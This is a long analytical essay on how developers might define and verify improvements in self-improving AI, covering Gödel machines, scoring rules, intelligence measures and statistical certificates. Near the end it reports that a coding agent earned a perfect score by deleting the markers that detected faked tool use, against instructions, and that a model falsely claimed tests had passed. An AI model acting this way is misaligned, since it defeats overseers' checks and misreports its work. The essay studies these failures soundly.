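Schmidhuber acknowledges that some true statements have no proof from the axioms, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore rewrites whose benefit it can't prove. Moser and colleagues conclude that every gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. A real machine must also ignore any rewrite whose proof needs more time or memory than it has. For some combinations of environment and utility function, the machine can never prove a target theorem. Schmidhuber thinks these restrictions shouldn't worry anyone, because where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either".

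That is a good reply if the aim is certainty, but people often improve things without a proof. Engineers keep changes that did well in tests, and they are often right to. Schmidhuber could answer that a Gödel machine can also take risks, since it only has to prove that the expected utility is higher, and it can use test results as premises. This works when the axioms state what the results imply about the future. When they don't, a Gödel machine would not make a change that had succeeded in 9 of 18 tries, though an engineer probably still would.

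Better theorem provers would help with only some of these cases. After the Lean proofs of VP ≠ VNP, it may be feasible to prove that a particular speed-up raises expected utility. But if the axioms imply nothing about p, there is no proof that the new way of choosing hypotheses is better, so even a stronger prover can't find one.

### Attempts to build one

A Gödel machine must be able to read exactly what its own software is about to do and change it safely while it runs. Most modern programming languages hide this information or restrict access to it, because people make mistakes when writing self-modifying programs. In their chapter, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber therefore designed a small language in which a running program can inspect and change both its variables and the list of things it will do next. Each basic step took about 20 nanoseconds on an ordinary PC from 2009, which gave the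 program about 50 million chances a second to inspect itself. A few basic functions stay fixed because self-modification has to end somewhere. For example, software can't change the processor's instruction set.

The Gödel machine was unfinished when the chapter appeared and still unfinished when Muehlhauser interviewed Steunebrink in October 2013. Steunebrink considered self-inspection solved but was less sure about the proofs, because a theorem prover would have to reason about running code that included the prover itself.

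He also mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. It extends Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it means that a machine can't approve a successor just because the successor will use the same axioms and act only on what it has proved. Neither the chapter nor the interview reports a useful rewrite that a machine found and proved for itself.

Steunebrink doubted that anyone could simply program a Gödel machine, run it and wait. He thought developers would have to spend a lot of time testing and correcting their systems, much as parents and schools do with children. As a hedge, he was also working on a different design, which Nivel, Thórisson, Steunebrink, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2013) describe in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*.

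Nivel and colleagues assume that a system's surroundings are too complex to describe fully in advance and keep changing, sometimes into states that neither the system nor its designers have seen before. Since the system's knowledge and computing power are also limited, they expect it to do its best rather than behave optimally. If they are right about the surroundings, detailed environment axioms may be false from the start or become false later, which is a serious objection to relying on them. A Gödel machine could use very broad axioms instead, but it could then prove less.

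Their own system starts with a small program and builds models of itself and its surroundings from experience. A prototype learned to hold real-time conversations with people by observing them. The design forbids the system to rewrite the part that manages its motivations, because such a rewrite might let it escape its designers' constraints. A Gödel machine has no such restriction and may change even its goals if it can prove that the change is better by its current goals.

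Later projects have kept the name "Gödel machine" more often than the requirement for proofs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that practical self-improving systems now rely on statistical estimates of whether a change helped. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof for each rewrite with a statistical certificate.

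## Other formal definitions of good reasoning and understanding

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that logic does not define good reasoning, because it concerns which statements follow from which others rather than which beliefs to adopt, keep or drop. He rejected the idea, which a Gödel machine's use of proof might suggest, that a system reasons well if it believes whatever follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself.

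### Harman's argument and a reply

Suppose the research assistant believes that a sample is pure and that any pure sample of this compound melts at 80 degrees. It follows that the sample melts at 80 degrees, but the assistant measures 74. It should probably give up one of its earlier beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* sets out three further objections from this debate. Every belief has infinitely many consequences, most of them useless, such as "the sample is pure or the moon is square". Some consequences matter but have proofs with more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. The author of a careful book can reasonably believe every claim in it and also believe that it contains a mistake, although those beliefs can't all be true.

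Several philosophers have tried to restore the link between logic and reasoning, among them John MacFarlane and Hartry Field, as Steinberger notes in *Three ways in which logic might be normative* (2018). Field's reply replaces belief with degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. If C follows from the premises A₁ to Aₙ, a reasoner's confidence, cr, should satisfy

cr(C) ≥ cr(A₁) + … + cr(Aₙ) − (n − 1)

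With five premises at 0.99 each, confidence in the conclusion should be at least 0.95. With 300 claims at 0.99 each, the lower bound is 297 − 299 = −2, which any level of confidence satisfies. The author can therefore be nearly sure of each claim and still doubt that all 300 are true. The assistant can satisfy the rule by becoming less confident that its sample is pure.

This is a good reply to the claim that logic has no special bearing on reasoning, but the rule makes a poor specification. A reasoner that is completely certain of every statement, including contradictions, satisfies it. Requiring zero confidence in contradictions excludes that reasoner but not one that is certain the Earth is flat and has adjusted its other beliefs to fit. The rule is also too strict when n is 0, because it then requires complete confidence in every logical truth, including those that nobody could prove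 in a lifetime.

### Scoring rules for predictions

Developers can score predictions against what happened. If a forecaster assigns probability q to an event, the squared error is (1 − q)² if the event occurs and q² if it doesn't. The logarithmic loss is −ln q if it occurs and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better for both.

These scoring rules are proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports q expects a squared error of

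p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when q = p. Absolute error lacks this property. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects an absolute error of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 but only 0.3 from reporting 1.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe, but this doesn't settle which of two forecasters is better. Suppose ten events all occur. Forecaster A gave nine of them a probability of 0.99 each and the other 0.01, while forecaster B gave each of the ten 0.65.

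| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| B | 0.123 | 0.431 |

A wins on squared error and B on logarithmic loss. Both rules are proper and both calculations are correct.

The disagreement arises because people might use the forecasts for different decisions. Suppose each event causes a loss of $100 unless someone has paid for a precaution. The precaution is worth buying when the forecast probability is higher than the precaution's price divided by $100. If the price is $10, a person who follows B buys it every time and spends $100 in total. A person who follows A buys it nine times and skips the tenth, for a total loss of $190. If the price is $80, B's follower never buys it and loses $1,000, while A's follower spends $720 and loses $100, for a total of $820.

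Squared error is proportional to the average extra cost of relying on a forecast instead of knowing the outcome, when every price for the precaution gets equal weight. Logarithmic loss gives more weight to very cheap and very expensive precautions, and A's forecast of 0.01 does the most damage when precautions are cheap. The developers' choice of scoring rule therefore determines which decisions count most.

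A claim such as "the successor has a lower squared error than the predecessor on these 1,000 questions" is still a usable specification, and anyone can check it once the answers are known. But it covers only those questions, and each must have an answer that people can eventually look up. A question such as "which hypothesis should the lab test next?" may never have one.

### Blackwell's ordering

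In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell developed a way to rank sources of information without choosing weights. One source ranks above another only if it is at least as useful to every decision-maker, whatever their goals and prior beliefs.

Blackwell proved that this strict requirement is equivalent to a simple one. Let P(s | θ) be the probability that source X gives signal s when the true state is θ, and let Q(t | θ) be the same for source Y and signal t. X ranks at least as high as Y exactly when someone could produce Y's signals by adding noise to X's:

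Q(t | θ) = Σₛ G(t | s) P(s | θ)

where G describes the noise and doesn't depend on θ. For example, take a yes-or-no test that is right 90 percent of the time in either state. Reversing a quarter of its results at random gives a test that is right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70 percent of the time. The 90 percent test is therefore at least as good as any such 70 percent test for every purpose.

Many pairs have no such relation. Suppose half of 100 hypotheses are good. The old assistant recommends all 50 good ones and 25 bad ones, while the new one recommends 25 of the good ones and no bad ones.

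| Cost of missing a good hypothesis | Cost of testing a bad one | Lowest total cost with Old | Lowest total cost with New |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 25 | 50 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 25 |

In the first row, a lab with the new assistant does best by testing every hypothesis, including those the assistant didn't recommend. In the second row, a lab with the old assistant does best by testing nothing. Each assistant is better for one of the labs, so Blackwell's ordering ranks neither above the other.

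An approval test based on the ordering would protect every user from a worse successor, but it would reject many upgrades that most users want. Developers who know how bad each mistake is could accept more of them, but judging upgrades that way means choosing a goal.

The ordering also assumes that people draw every conclusion their information supports, which is a weakness in an account of reasoning. A table of measurements ranks at least as high as the best analysis of it, since anyone could in principle work out the analysis from the table. If an upgrade lets the assistant draw more conclusions from the same data, comparing the input data won't show the improvement. Developers can compare the assistants' outputs instead, as in the example above, but they need to know how often each assistant recommends good and bad hypotheses.

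### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter try to cover every goal with one number. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. The formal definition is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ ranges over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

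The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns does well in the environments with the most weight.

The definition captures generality well. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does nothing useful outside chess, and Legg and Hutter argue that a crude learner that remembers which actions were rewarded would score higher. The definition also separates intelligence from luck. In one of their examples, a questioner repeatedly offers a player a $10 note. The player gets the note by answering "yes" the first twelve times, but is shot for answering "yes" the thirteenth time. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no"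 and survive, but across all environments, noticing patterns leads to more reward.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the score is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

The weights would be a problem for the research assistant even if someone could compute them. If the shortest description of a laboratory problem takes 1,000 bits, the problem's weight is 2^−1000, so going from total failure to complete success on it would raise the score by less than 10^−300. A loss of one part in a billion on a game that takes 20 bits to describe would far outweigh that gain.

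The choice of programming language, or reference machine, is a deeper problem. Switching machines changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any object by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that intelligence scores lack this stability.

One of Leike and Hutter's constructions uses an environment with two possible first actions, one leading to the maximum reward forever and the other to none. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight and shares the rest among all the others. Any agent that makes the right first move then scores above 0.999, and any other scores below 0.001. Whoever designs the measure can choose which move is right, and so can make any given agent fail, including AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible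 score on its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable way of acting, even doing nothing, can get as close as desired to the top score with a suitable choice of reference machine.

One response is to allow only natural machines, but nobody has found a good definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter consider requiring a short translation program in each direction between the chosen machine and a standard one, but choosing the standard machine raises the same problem. The requirement may also exclude few machines, because a machine can give all but a thousandth of the weight to a favored environment while making other programs only about 10 bits longer, and a rule such as "do nothing" has a very short description.

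Prediction is more robust than action to the choice of reference machine. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says that this choice matters only for short sequences of data, and that people can lengthen a short sequence by putting existing knowledge in front of it. A predictor that makes a mistake also sees the right answer and can try again, but an agent may never get a second chance, or may never try the action that would have shown it was wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says that adding exploration can help AIXI overcome a bad starting point. Exploration doesn't fix the measure, though, and Leike and Hutter warn that the exploration needed can be extremely damaging or dangerous.

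*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to justify the weights on those environments. That criticism seems right when developers already know which problems they care about. They could weight those problems directly, although the resulting measure would no longer be universal.

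### Bounded optimality

None of the definitions so far charges a system for the time it spends thinking. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from the fact that perfect play in chess is useless as a requirement, since a program that searched for the best move could take 10^50 times too long. They instead ask for the best program that a particular machine can run:

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, **E**)

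An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine would do better on average. L_M is the set of programs that machine M can run, E is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the expected utility of program l on that machine. If L_M is finite, at least one program always meets this requirement. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and at least one of them must be the best at tournament chess.

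Russell and Subramanian work out small cases completely. In one, an agent has three methods of choosing an action, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline arrives at random within 10 seconds, and the agent then acts on the best answer it has finished. Running the 2-second method and then the 5-second one yields 0.2 if the deadline comes between 2 and 7 seconds and 0.5 if it comes later, so the expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No other sequence does better. Starting with the slowest method has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

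The best program depends on both the machine and the deadline. On a computer twice as fast, the slowest method would take 3.5 seconds, and running it alone would earn 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, compared with 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.375 for the original sequence. If the deadline always came at exactly 8 seconds, the slowest method would be best even on the original computer.

This is probably the most useful definition in this section for engineers, because it accounts for both the benefits of thinking and the time it takes. In a simulated mail-sorting machine, Russell and Subramanian's best sequence of neural networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network at the ideal sorting speed, with no extra hardware. They also define a more forgiving version, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least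 as well as any other program on the original machine once the environments are complex enough.

Bounded optimality specifies how well a system should use its computer to reach a goal, but developers must first supply the environments, their probabilities and a utility function that states the goal. They can do this for mail sorting, because letters arrive at a measurable rate and each belongs in a particular bin. For the research assistant, all three are missing, and the Gödel machine also needs them to calculate expected utility.

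### Logical induction

People are often unsure about facts that they could in principle work out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) say in *Logical Induction* that a major obstacle to studying such uncertainty is that it isn't clear what would count as a solution. Researchers had mostly listed properties that a good reasoner should have.

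Garrabrant and colleagues replace most of the list with one criterion, based on a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, anyone can buy or sell shares at a price equal to the reasoner's probability for the statement that day. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements. An outcome counts as possible if it is consistent, by simple logic, with what has been proved so far. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The reasoner is a logical inductor if the market can't be exploited by any trader whose strategy is computable in polynomial time.

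This criterion has strong consequences. If a price kept swinging between 30 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, so a logical inductor's prices must converge. If a simple program produces an endless list of true theorems and the reasoner keeps pricing them too low, a trader can buy them and wait for the proofs, so the reasoner must learn to trust the list before it has proofs of the individual items. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones. If the late digits of π have no pattern that the reasoner can find in time, it learns to give each possible value of a digit a probability of about 10 percent.

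A logical inductor also learns to trust its own future judgment. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 80 percent, it now gives the statement at least about 80 percent. Accepting high confidence instead of proof partly avoids the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for systems that require proof. However, this self-trust result applies to the same algorithm after more thought. It doesn't cover a successor with different code unless someone shows that the successor belongs to the same process.

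All this holds only in the long run. Suppose a reasoner gives 1 + 1 = 2 a probability of zero for its first trillion days and then switches to the prices of a logical inductor. Traders can win only a finite amount in those trillion days, so the reasoner still satisfies the criterion. Observing a reasoner for any fixed period would therefore give a gate no evidence about whether it was a logical inductor.

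Garrabrant and colleagues built an algorithm that satisfies the criterion, but they call it impractical because it wastes resources and may take a very long time to reach good beliefs. It also has no method for choosing which questions to work on. They claim only that the criterion captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" about logical facts. The criterion can't be used to rank two logical inductors, even if one learns in an hour what takes the other a million years.

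### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, an AI researcher, makes speed of learning the whole definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can buy it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills. With some of the detail removed, the formula is

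intelligence = average over tasks of [ weight × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system saw in training. Priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. The full version also averages over possible courses of training that reach a required level of skill.

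Suppose the old assistant learns a laboratory technique with priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.8, and the difficulty is 0.5. It scores 0.5 ÷ 1.0 = 0.5. If the successor reaches the same skill with the same priors and 0.3 of experience, it scores 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. The successor's higher score matches the common view that a quick learner is more intelligent than a slow one.

But suppose the successor needs less experience because its developers built more knowledge into it, raising its priors to 0.7. Its score is again 0.5 ÷ 1.0 = 0.5, so by this definition it has not improved. Chollet intends this result because the developers did the learning. But the result gives a lab that needs an assistant familiar with the technique a reason to choose a different property.

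The definition also depends on which tasks it covers and how much weight each one gets. Chollet accepts this and argues that measures of general AI should use human intelligence, and knowledge similar to what humans start with, as their reference point. His formal version measures knowledge with Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) notes that people can quantify the terms in other ways, although two such versions might rank the same two systems differently.

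*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but describes efficient learning as one sign of it. That seems fair, because a mathematician who spends ten years on one theorem may learn nothing quickly and still reason very well.

### Understanding as compression

Developers might also want a successor that understands more. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin has long argued that to comprehend something is to compress it, and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld has developed a similar account. A standard way to measure compression adds two lengths:

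total length = L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis H, and L(D | H) is the number needed to record the data D with the help of H. Suppose a student has 1,000 measurements of how far a ball fell in a given time, which take 20 bits each, or 20,000 in total. Stating the rule that distance equals 4.9 times the square of the time might take 200 bits. If recording each measurement's small departure from the rule takes 5 bits, the rule and the departures together take 5,200 bits. A bare list of the data saves nothing, and a vague rule saves almost nothing because it doesn't narrow down the measurements. Judging hypotheses by compression therefore avoids the useless ones that would win if they were judged only by fit to past data or only by probability of being true.

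Compression is closely related to logarithmic loss. An event with forecast probability q takes about −log₂ q bits to record, so the ten events in the earlier example would take 6.8 bits with A's forecasts and 6.2 with B's.

No general method can prove that a compressed file is as short as possible, because that would require computing Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. But if the successor produces a shorter program that prints the same data, anyone can check the improvement by running the program and counting its bits. The count has to include any decompressor, since otherwise the decompressor could contain all the data and need no file. This penalizes large systems. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 2 gigabytes, so if developers count its weights in full, it can't show any saving on a 1-gigabyte dataset.

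Good compression can also occur without understanding. The axioms of arithmetic fit on a page and imply infinitely many theorems, but someone who has only memorized them doesn't understand number theory. Wilkenfeld allows for this by considering how much useful information a person can generate from what they have stored, which requires a definition of "useful".

A second objection is that a model can compress data well without capturing causes. A falling barometer predicts a storm, so a model that links the two can compress weather records, but holding up the needle would not prevent the storm. Richer data, including what happens when people move the needle, would expose the mistake of treating it as a cause. The compression account can therefore partly answer this objection, but only if the developers choose the right data.

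### Grasping an explanation

Many philosophers start from explanation instead. Michael Strevens holds that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. This definition distinguishes the person with the barometer from a meteorologist, but it doesn't define "grasp". Having the explanation isn't enough, as Fortnow found with the proof he had checked as a student.

Alison Hills analyzes grasping why something is true as a set of abilities to follow an explanation of it, give one in your own words, and draw the right conclusion when the reasons change. Henk de Regt's related test for scientific theories is whether scientists can see roughly what a theory implies without doing the full calculation. Kareem Khalifa doubts that grasping adds anything special and treats understanding as good scientific knowledge of explanations.

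Abilities are the most promising basis for a specification, because people can test them. James Woodward's work on causal explanation suggests how to write one. He argues that a good explanation answers questions about what would have happened under different conditions. For a simple electrical circuit, the requirement could be:

for all voltages V and resistances R in a given range, New's answer for the current equals V ÷ R

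This definition is exact, and developers might be able to prove that a system meets it. A pocket calculator programmed with the formula also meets it, and few people would say that the calculator understands electricity. The philosopher Ned Block raised the same difficulty for conversation, with an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table. Developers can reply that they care only about correct answers, in which case they don't need the word "understanding". If they care about more than that, they must specify something about how the system reaches its answers, and the philosophers haven't agreed on what to specify.

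The circuit also has a known formula, which a new area of science lacks. In a new area, correctly answering what would happen if conditions changed is a reasonable goal, but the only independent way to define "correctly" is to do the experiments.

Requiring the explanation to be true is also a problem, because good explanations can contain false assumptions. The ideal gas law explains how gases behave by treating molecules as points that don't attract each other, although real molecules have size and do attract each other. Catherine Elgin concludes that understanding can rest on useful falsehoods. If she is right, a gate that required literally true explanations would reject much of good science. Strevens replies that such an idealization correctly indicates which details make no difference. Applying his view in the gate would require knowing which details matter, and that is a large part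 of what the assistant is supposed to find out.

### The definitions compared

| Definition | Can anyone compute it? | Ranking | Choices it depends on | Guarantee at a finite time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper scoring rule | Yes, once the outcomes are known | Total for one rule, but rules can disagree | Questions and scoring rule | Only for the questions scored |
| Blackwell's ordering | Yes, for finite lists of states and signals with known probabilities | Partial | Possible states, but no goal | Yes, on average for every decision |
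| Universal intelligence | No | Total for one reference machine | Reference machine, which sets the weights of environments | None for any particular task |
| Bounded optimality | In principle, for finite programs and environments | Total by expected utility | Machine, environments and utility function | Yes, on average, but the asymptotic version covers only complex enough environments |
| Logical induction | An algorithm exists, but no finite record shows whether a system qualifies | None, only pass or fail | Theorem prover and permitted traders | None |
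| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Not in its exact form | Total for fixed tasks and weights | Tasks, weights and required skill | Only for the chosen tasks |
| Compression | Yes for a given file, but not for the shortest possible one | Total for fixed data and programming language | Data and programming language | Only for the data compressed |
| Grasping an explanation | No general formula | Partial | Which abilities count | Only for abilities that someone can specify and prove |

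## Statistical tests and benchmark scores used in place of a specification

Developers who regularly release new models can't wait for an agreed definition of good reasoning, so they choose a test, run the old and new models on it, and treat the one that scores higher as better. The result is a proxy score, a measurable quantity used in place of the quality they want.

A successor can score higher by luck, and statistical methods can keep that risk small. It can also score higher without reasoning any better, and more results from the same test won't reveal that.

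### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change will help. The Statistical Gödel Machine, designed by Wu and colleagues, instead requires a statistical certificate, a test result that would rarely occur if the change didn't help. This certificate can be wrong, unlike the one for a greatest common divisor, but the developers set the acceptable risk of error in advance.

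They begin by declaring a score between 0 and 1 and a set of examples. If U(s) is the expected score of system s on a randomly drawn example, the true gain from replacing s with a candidate c is μ = U(c) − U(s). Each attempt to replace the current system has five steps:

1. Propose several changes and try them out on development data.
2. Pick one candidate and freeze it, along with the current system, the score, the way of drawing examples and the statistical test.
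3. Reserve an error budget αₖ for this attempt, the kth, before seeing any of its results.
4. Draw new examples, run both systems on each one and record the differences.
5. Install the candidate only if the differences pass the test at level αₖ. Otherwise keep the current system.

Each test of a candidate upgrade uses up the error budget allotted to it even if the candidate fails, because every attempt is another chance of a false success. Freezing the candidate before drawing the test examples stops developers from choosing whichever candidate happens to suit those examples.

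One suitable series of budgets is αₖ = 0.05/[k(k+1)], which allows 2.5 percent for the first attempt, 0.83 percent for the second and 0.42 percent for the third. Since 1/[k(k+1)] = 1/k − 1/(k+1), the first K budgets add up to 0.05 × [1 − 1/(K+1)], which is always less than 0.05. Therefore

P(the system ever accepts a change with μ ≤ 0) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = 0.05

The trajectory guarantee is that, if the score and the set of examples never change, there is at least a 95 percent probability that every accepted change raises the expected score. The proof only adds up the chances of error, so the attempts don't have to be independent, and developers can use what they learned from earlier attempts to choose the next candidate.

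The guarantee assumes that no candidate can alter the scoring code, the confirmation data or the record of spent budgets, so it doesn't cover a system that rewrites its own verifier. The original Gödel machine may do this if it has a proof.

### Three experiments

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a problem small enough for them to know the true effect of every change. A program estimates areas under curves by cutting them into slices, and each proposal changes the number of slices. The score is the share of 36 areas that the program estimates to within 0.001. The table gives averages over 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each.

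| Rule for accepting a change | Runs with at least one bad acceptance | Final score | Paired results per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check on eight examples | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Quick check, then a separate test at the 5% level | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Quick check, then the Statistical Gödel Machine's test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The full method avoided errors that the quick check made in most runs, but it used about nine times as much evidence and gained only two points. It did no better than separate tests at the 5 percent level. When the researchers required accuracy to within 0.0001, even the quick check made no errors, and it needed only a third of the evidence to reach the same final score as the full method.

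A second experiment used simulated changes whose measured effects were noisier. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted a bad change in at most 0.2 percent of runs, compared with 3.4 to 4.0 percent for separate tests. Nearly all the bad changes it avoided had no effect, and it missed more real improvements. In one setting where no change helped by more than 0.10, it accepted an average of 0.32 useful changes per run, while separate tests accepted 1.30. A strict lifetime error budget can do more harm by rejecting useful changes than it prevents by rejecting bad ones, especially when developers can easily undo a mistake.

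The third experiment used a real neural network, an image classifier. Wu and colleagues further trained three copies of it, each with a different learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The best copy scored 11.7 points higher than its predecessor on development images. They then tested both on 25,000 new random draws from a separate pool of images. The copy was right and the predecessor wrong on 3,941 draws, while the reverse was true on 954, so the system installed the copy.

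In the next round, the best of three new copies led by 0.43 points on the development images. On 25,000 new draws, it was right where its predecessor was wrong 401 times, and the reverse happened 405 times, so the system rejected it. On a final set of 12,804 images that had not been used in any decision, the rejected copy led by 0.04 points, so almost none of its development lead carried over.

### How much evidence a small gain needs

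The classifier's first gain was about 12 points, which is easy to confirm. Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is enough for a simple test to accept a true gain of μ with probability 1 − β:

n > (2/μ²) × [√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β)]²

For a gain of one percentage point, μ is 0.01 and 2/μ² is 20,000. If the developers want a 90 percent chance of accepting it, β is 0.1 and the second square root is 1.517. On the first attempt, αₖ is 0.025 and the first square root is 1.921. The square of their sum is 11.82, so the developers need about 236,000 paired results. By the hundredth attempt, αₖ is about 0.000005 and they need about 503,000.

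| True gain | Pairs needed on the first attempt | Pairs needed on the hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 236,000 | 503,000 |
| 5 percentage points | 9,500 | 20,100 |
| 10 percentage points | 2,400 | 5,000 |

Making 100 attempts only about doubles the number of pairs needed for each attempt, but halving the gain quadruples it. Testing all 100 attempts at a one-point gain would take about 45 million pairs in total. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing faults in real software, has 500 tasks.

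These numbers are sufficient but can be larger than necessary, because the formula assumes the noisiest possible scores. In the classifier's first round, the two versions differed in correctness on only about a fifth of the images. At that rate, a test that counts only those images would need roughly 21,000 pairs to confirm a one-point gain on the first attempt. Collecting that many is practical when each example is an image, but not for a research assistant if checking each hypothesis takes a week of laboratory work.

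The system will also eventually stop accepting changes if the evidence per attempt is capped. Suppose each attempt can use only ten yes-or-no results. A useless change has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect record, and from the seventh attempt on, the error budget is smaller than that, so even ten successes out of ten would fail the test. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that, with yes-or-no results and a fixed cap, a system almost surely accepts only finitely many changes, even if every proposal is a real improvement. Developers can avoid this by collecting more evidence in later attempts.

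### A certificate for the declared score

The certificate for the image classifier applies to one trained copy and one pool of images. It doesn't show that the same learning rate would help in another training run, or that the copy is better on photographs from elsewhere. Developers could get evidence for either claim by declaring a different score and drawing different examples.

This method can't give them evidence that they declared the right score. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, careful accounting of errors "cannot repair a misspecified objective". Suppose the research assistant's score is the share of its hypotheses that experiments confirm. A successor that proposes only things everyone already knows might raise this share from 30 to 90 percent. By the formula above, about 66 pairs are enough to certify a gain that large. The certificate would be valid, but the lab would have a much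 less useful assistant.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses neither proofs nor error budgets. Its system starts with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, run and edit code. The agent examines its failures on a benchmark, chooses an improvement and edits its own code to add it, but the language model's weights never change. If the new agent can still edit code, the system adds it to an archive. The system then picks the next agent to modify from the archive, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.

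After 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had added useful features, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one.

Much of this improvement was real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which was not used in its development. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the original agent.

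Two of that agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A rule that required every change to raise the score would have rejected both, and their descendants would never have been created. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept them because it accepts almost any agent that still works and uses scores only to decide which to develop further.

### A perfect score for removing the markers

Zhang and colleagues also used the system on a different problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false reports of tool use. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote that it had run the tests and that all of them had passed, although it had run nothing.

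To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output. Agents could score up to 1 by avoiding this and up to 2 by also using tools in every call to the model.

One agent scored 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting invented results from the model's text. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that added the markers. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer detect them. This second agent had been told not to change the markers, and the researchers had hidden the detector's code from it. They found that such cheating was more common when agents could see that code.

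The researchers wanted the model to stop pretending, but the test measured whether markers appeared in its text. A statistical certificate would not have detected the difference, because the cheating agent's score was perfect and more trials would only have confirmed it. The Statistical Gödel Machine's rule that candidates can't change the evaluator would have prevented this trick, provided the developers realized that the marker code was part of the evaluator. They might have missed this because the marker code was in the agent's own code, which the agent was supposed to edit.

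### A score as a guide to future improvement

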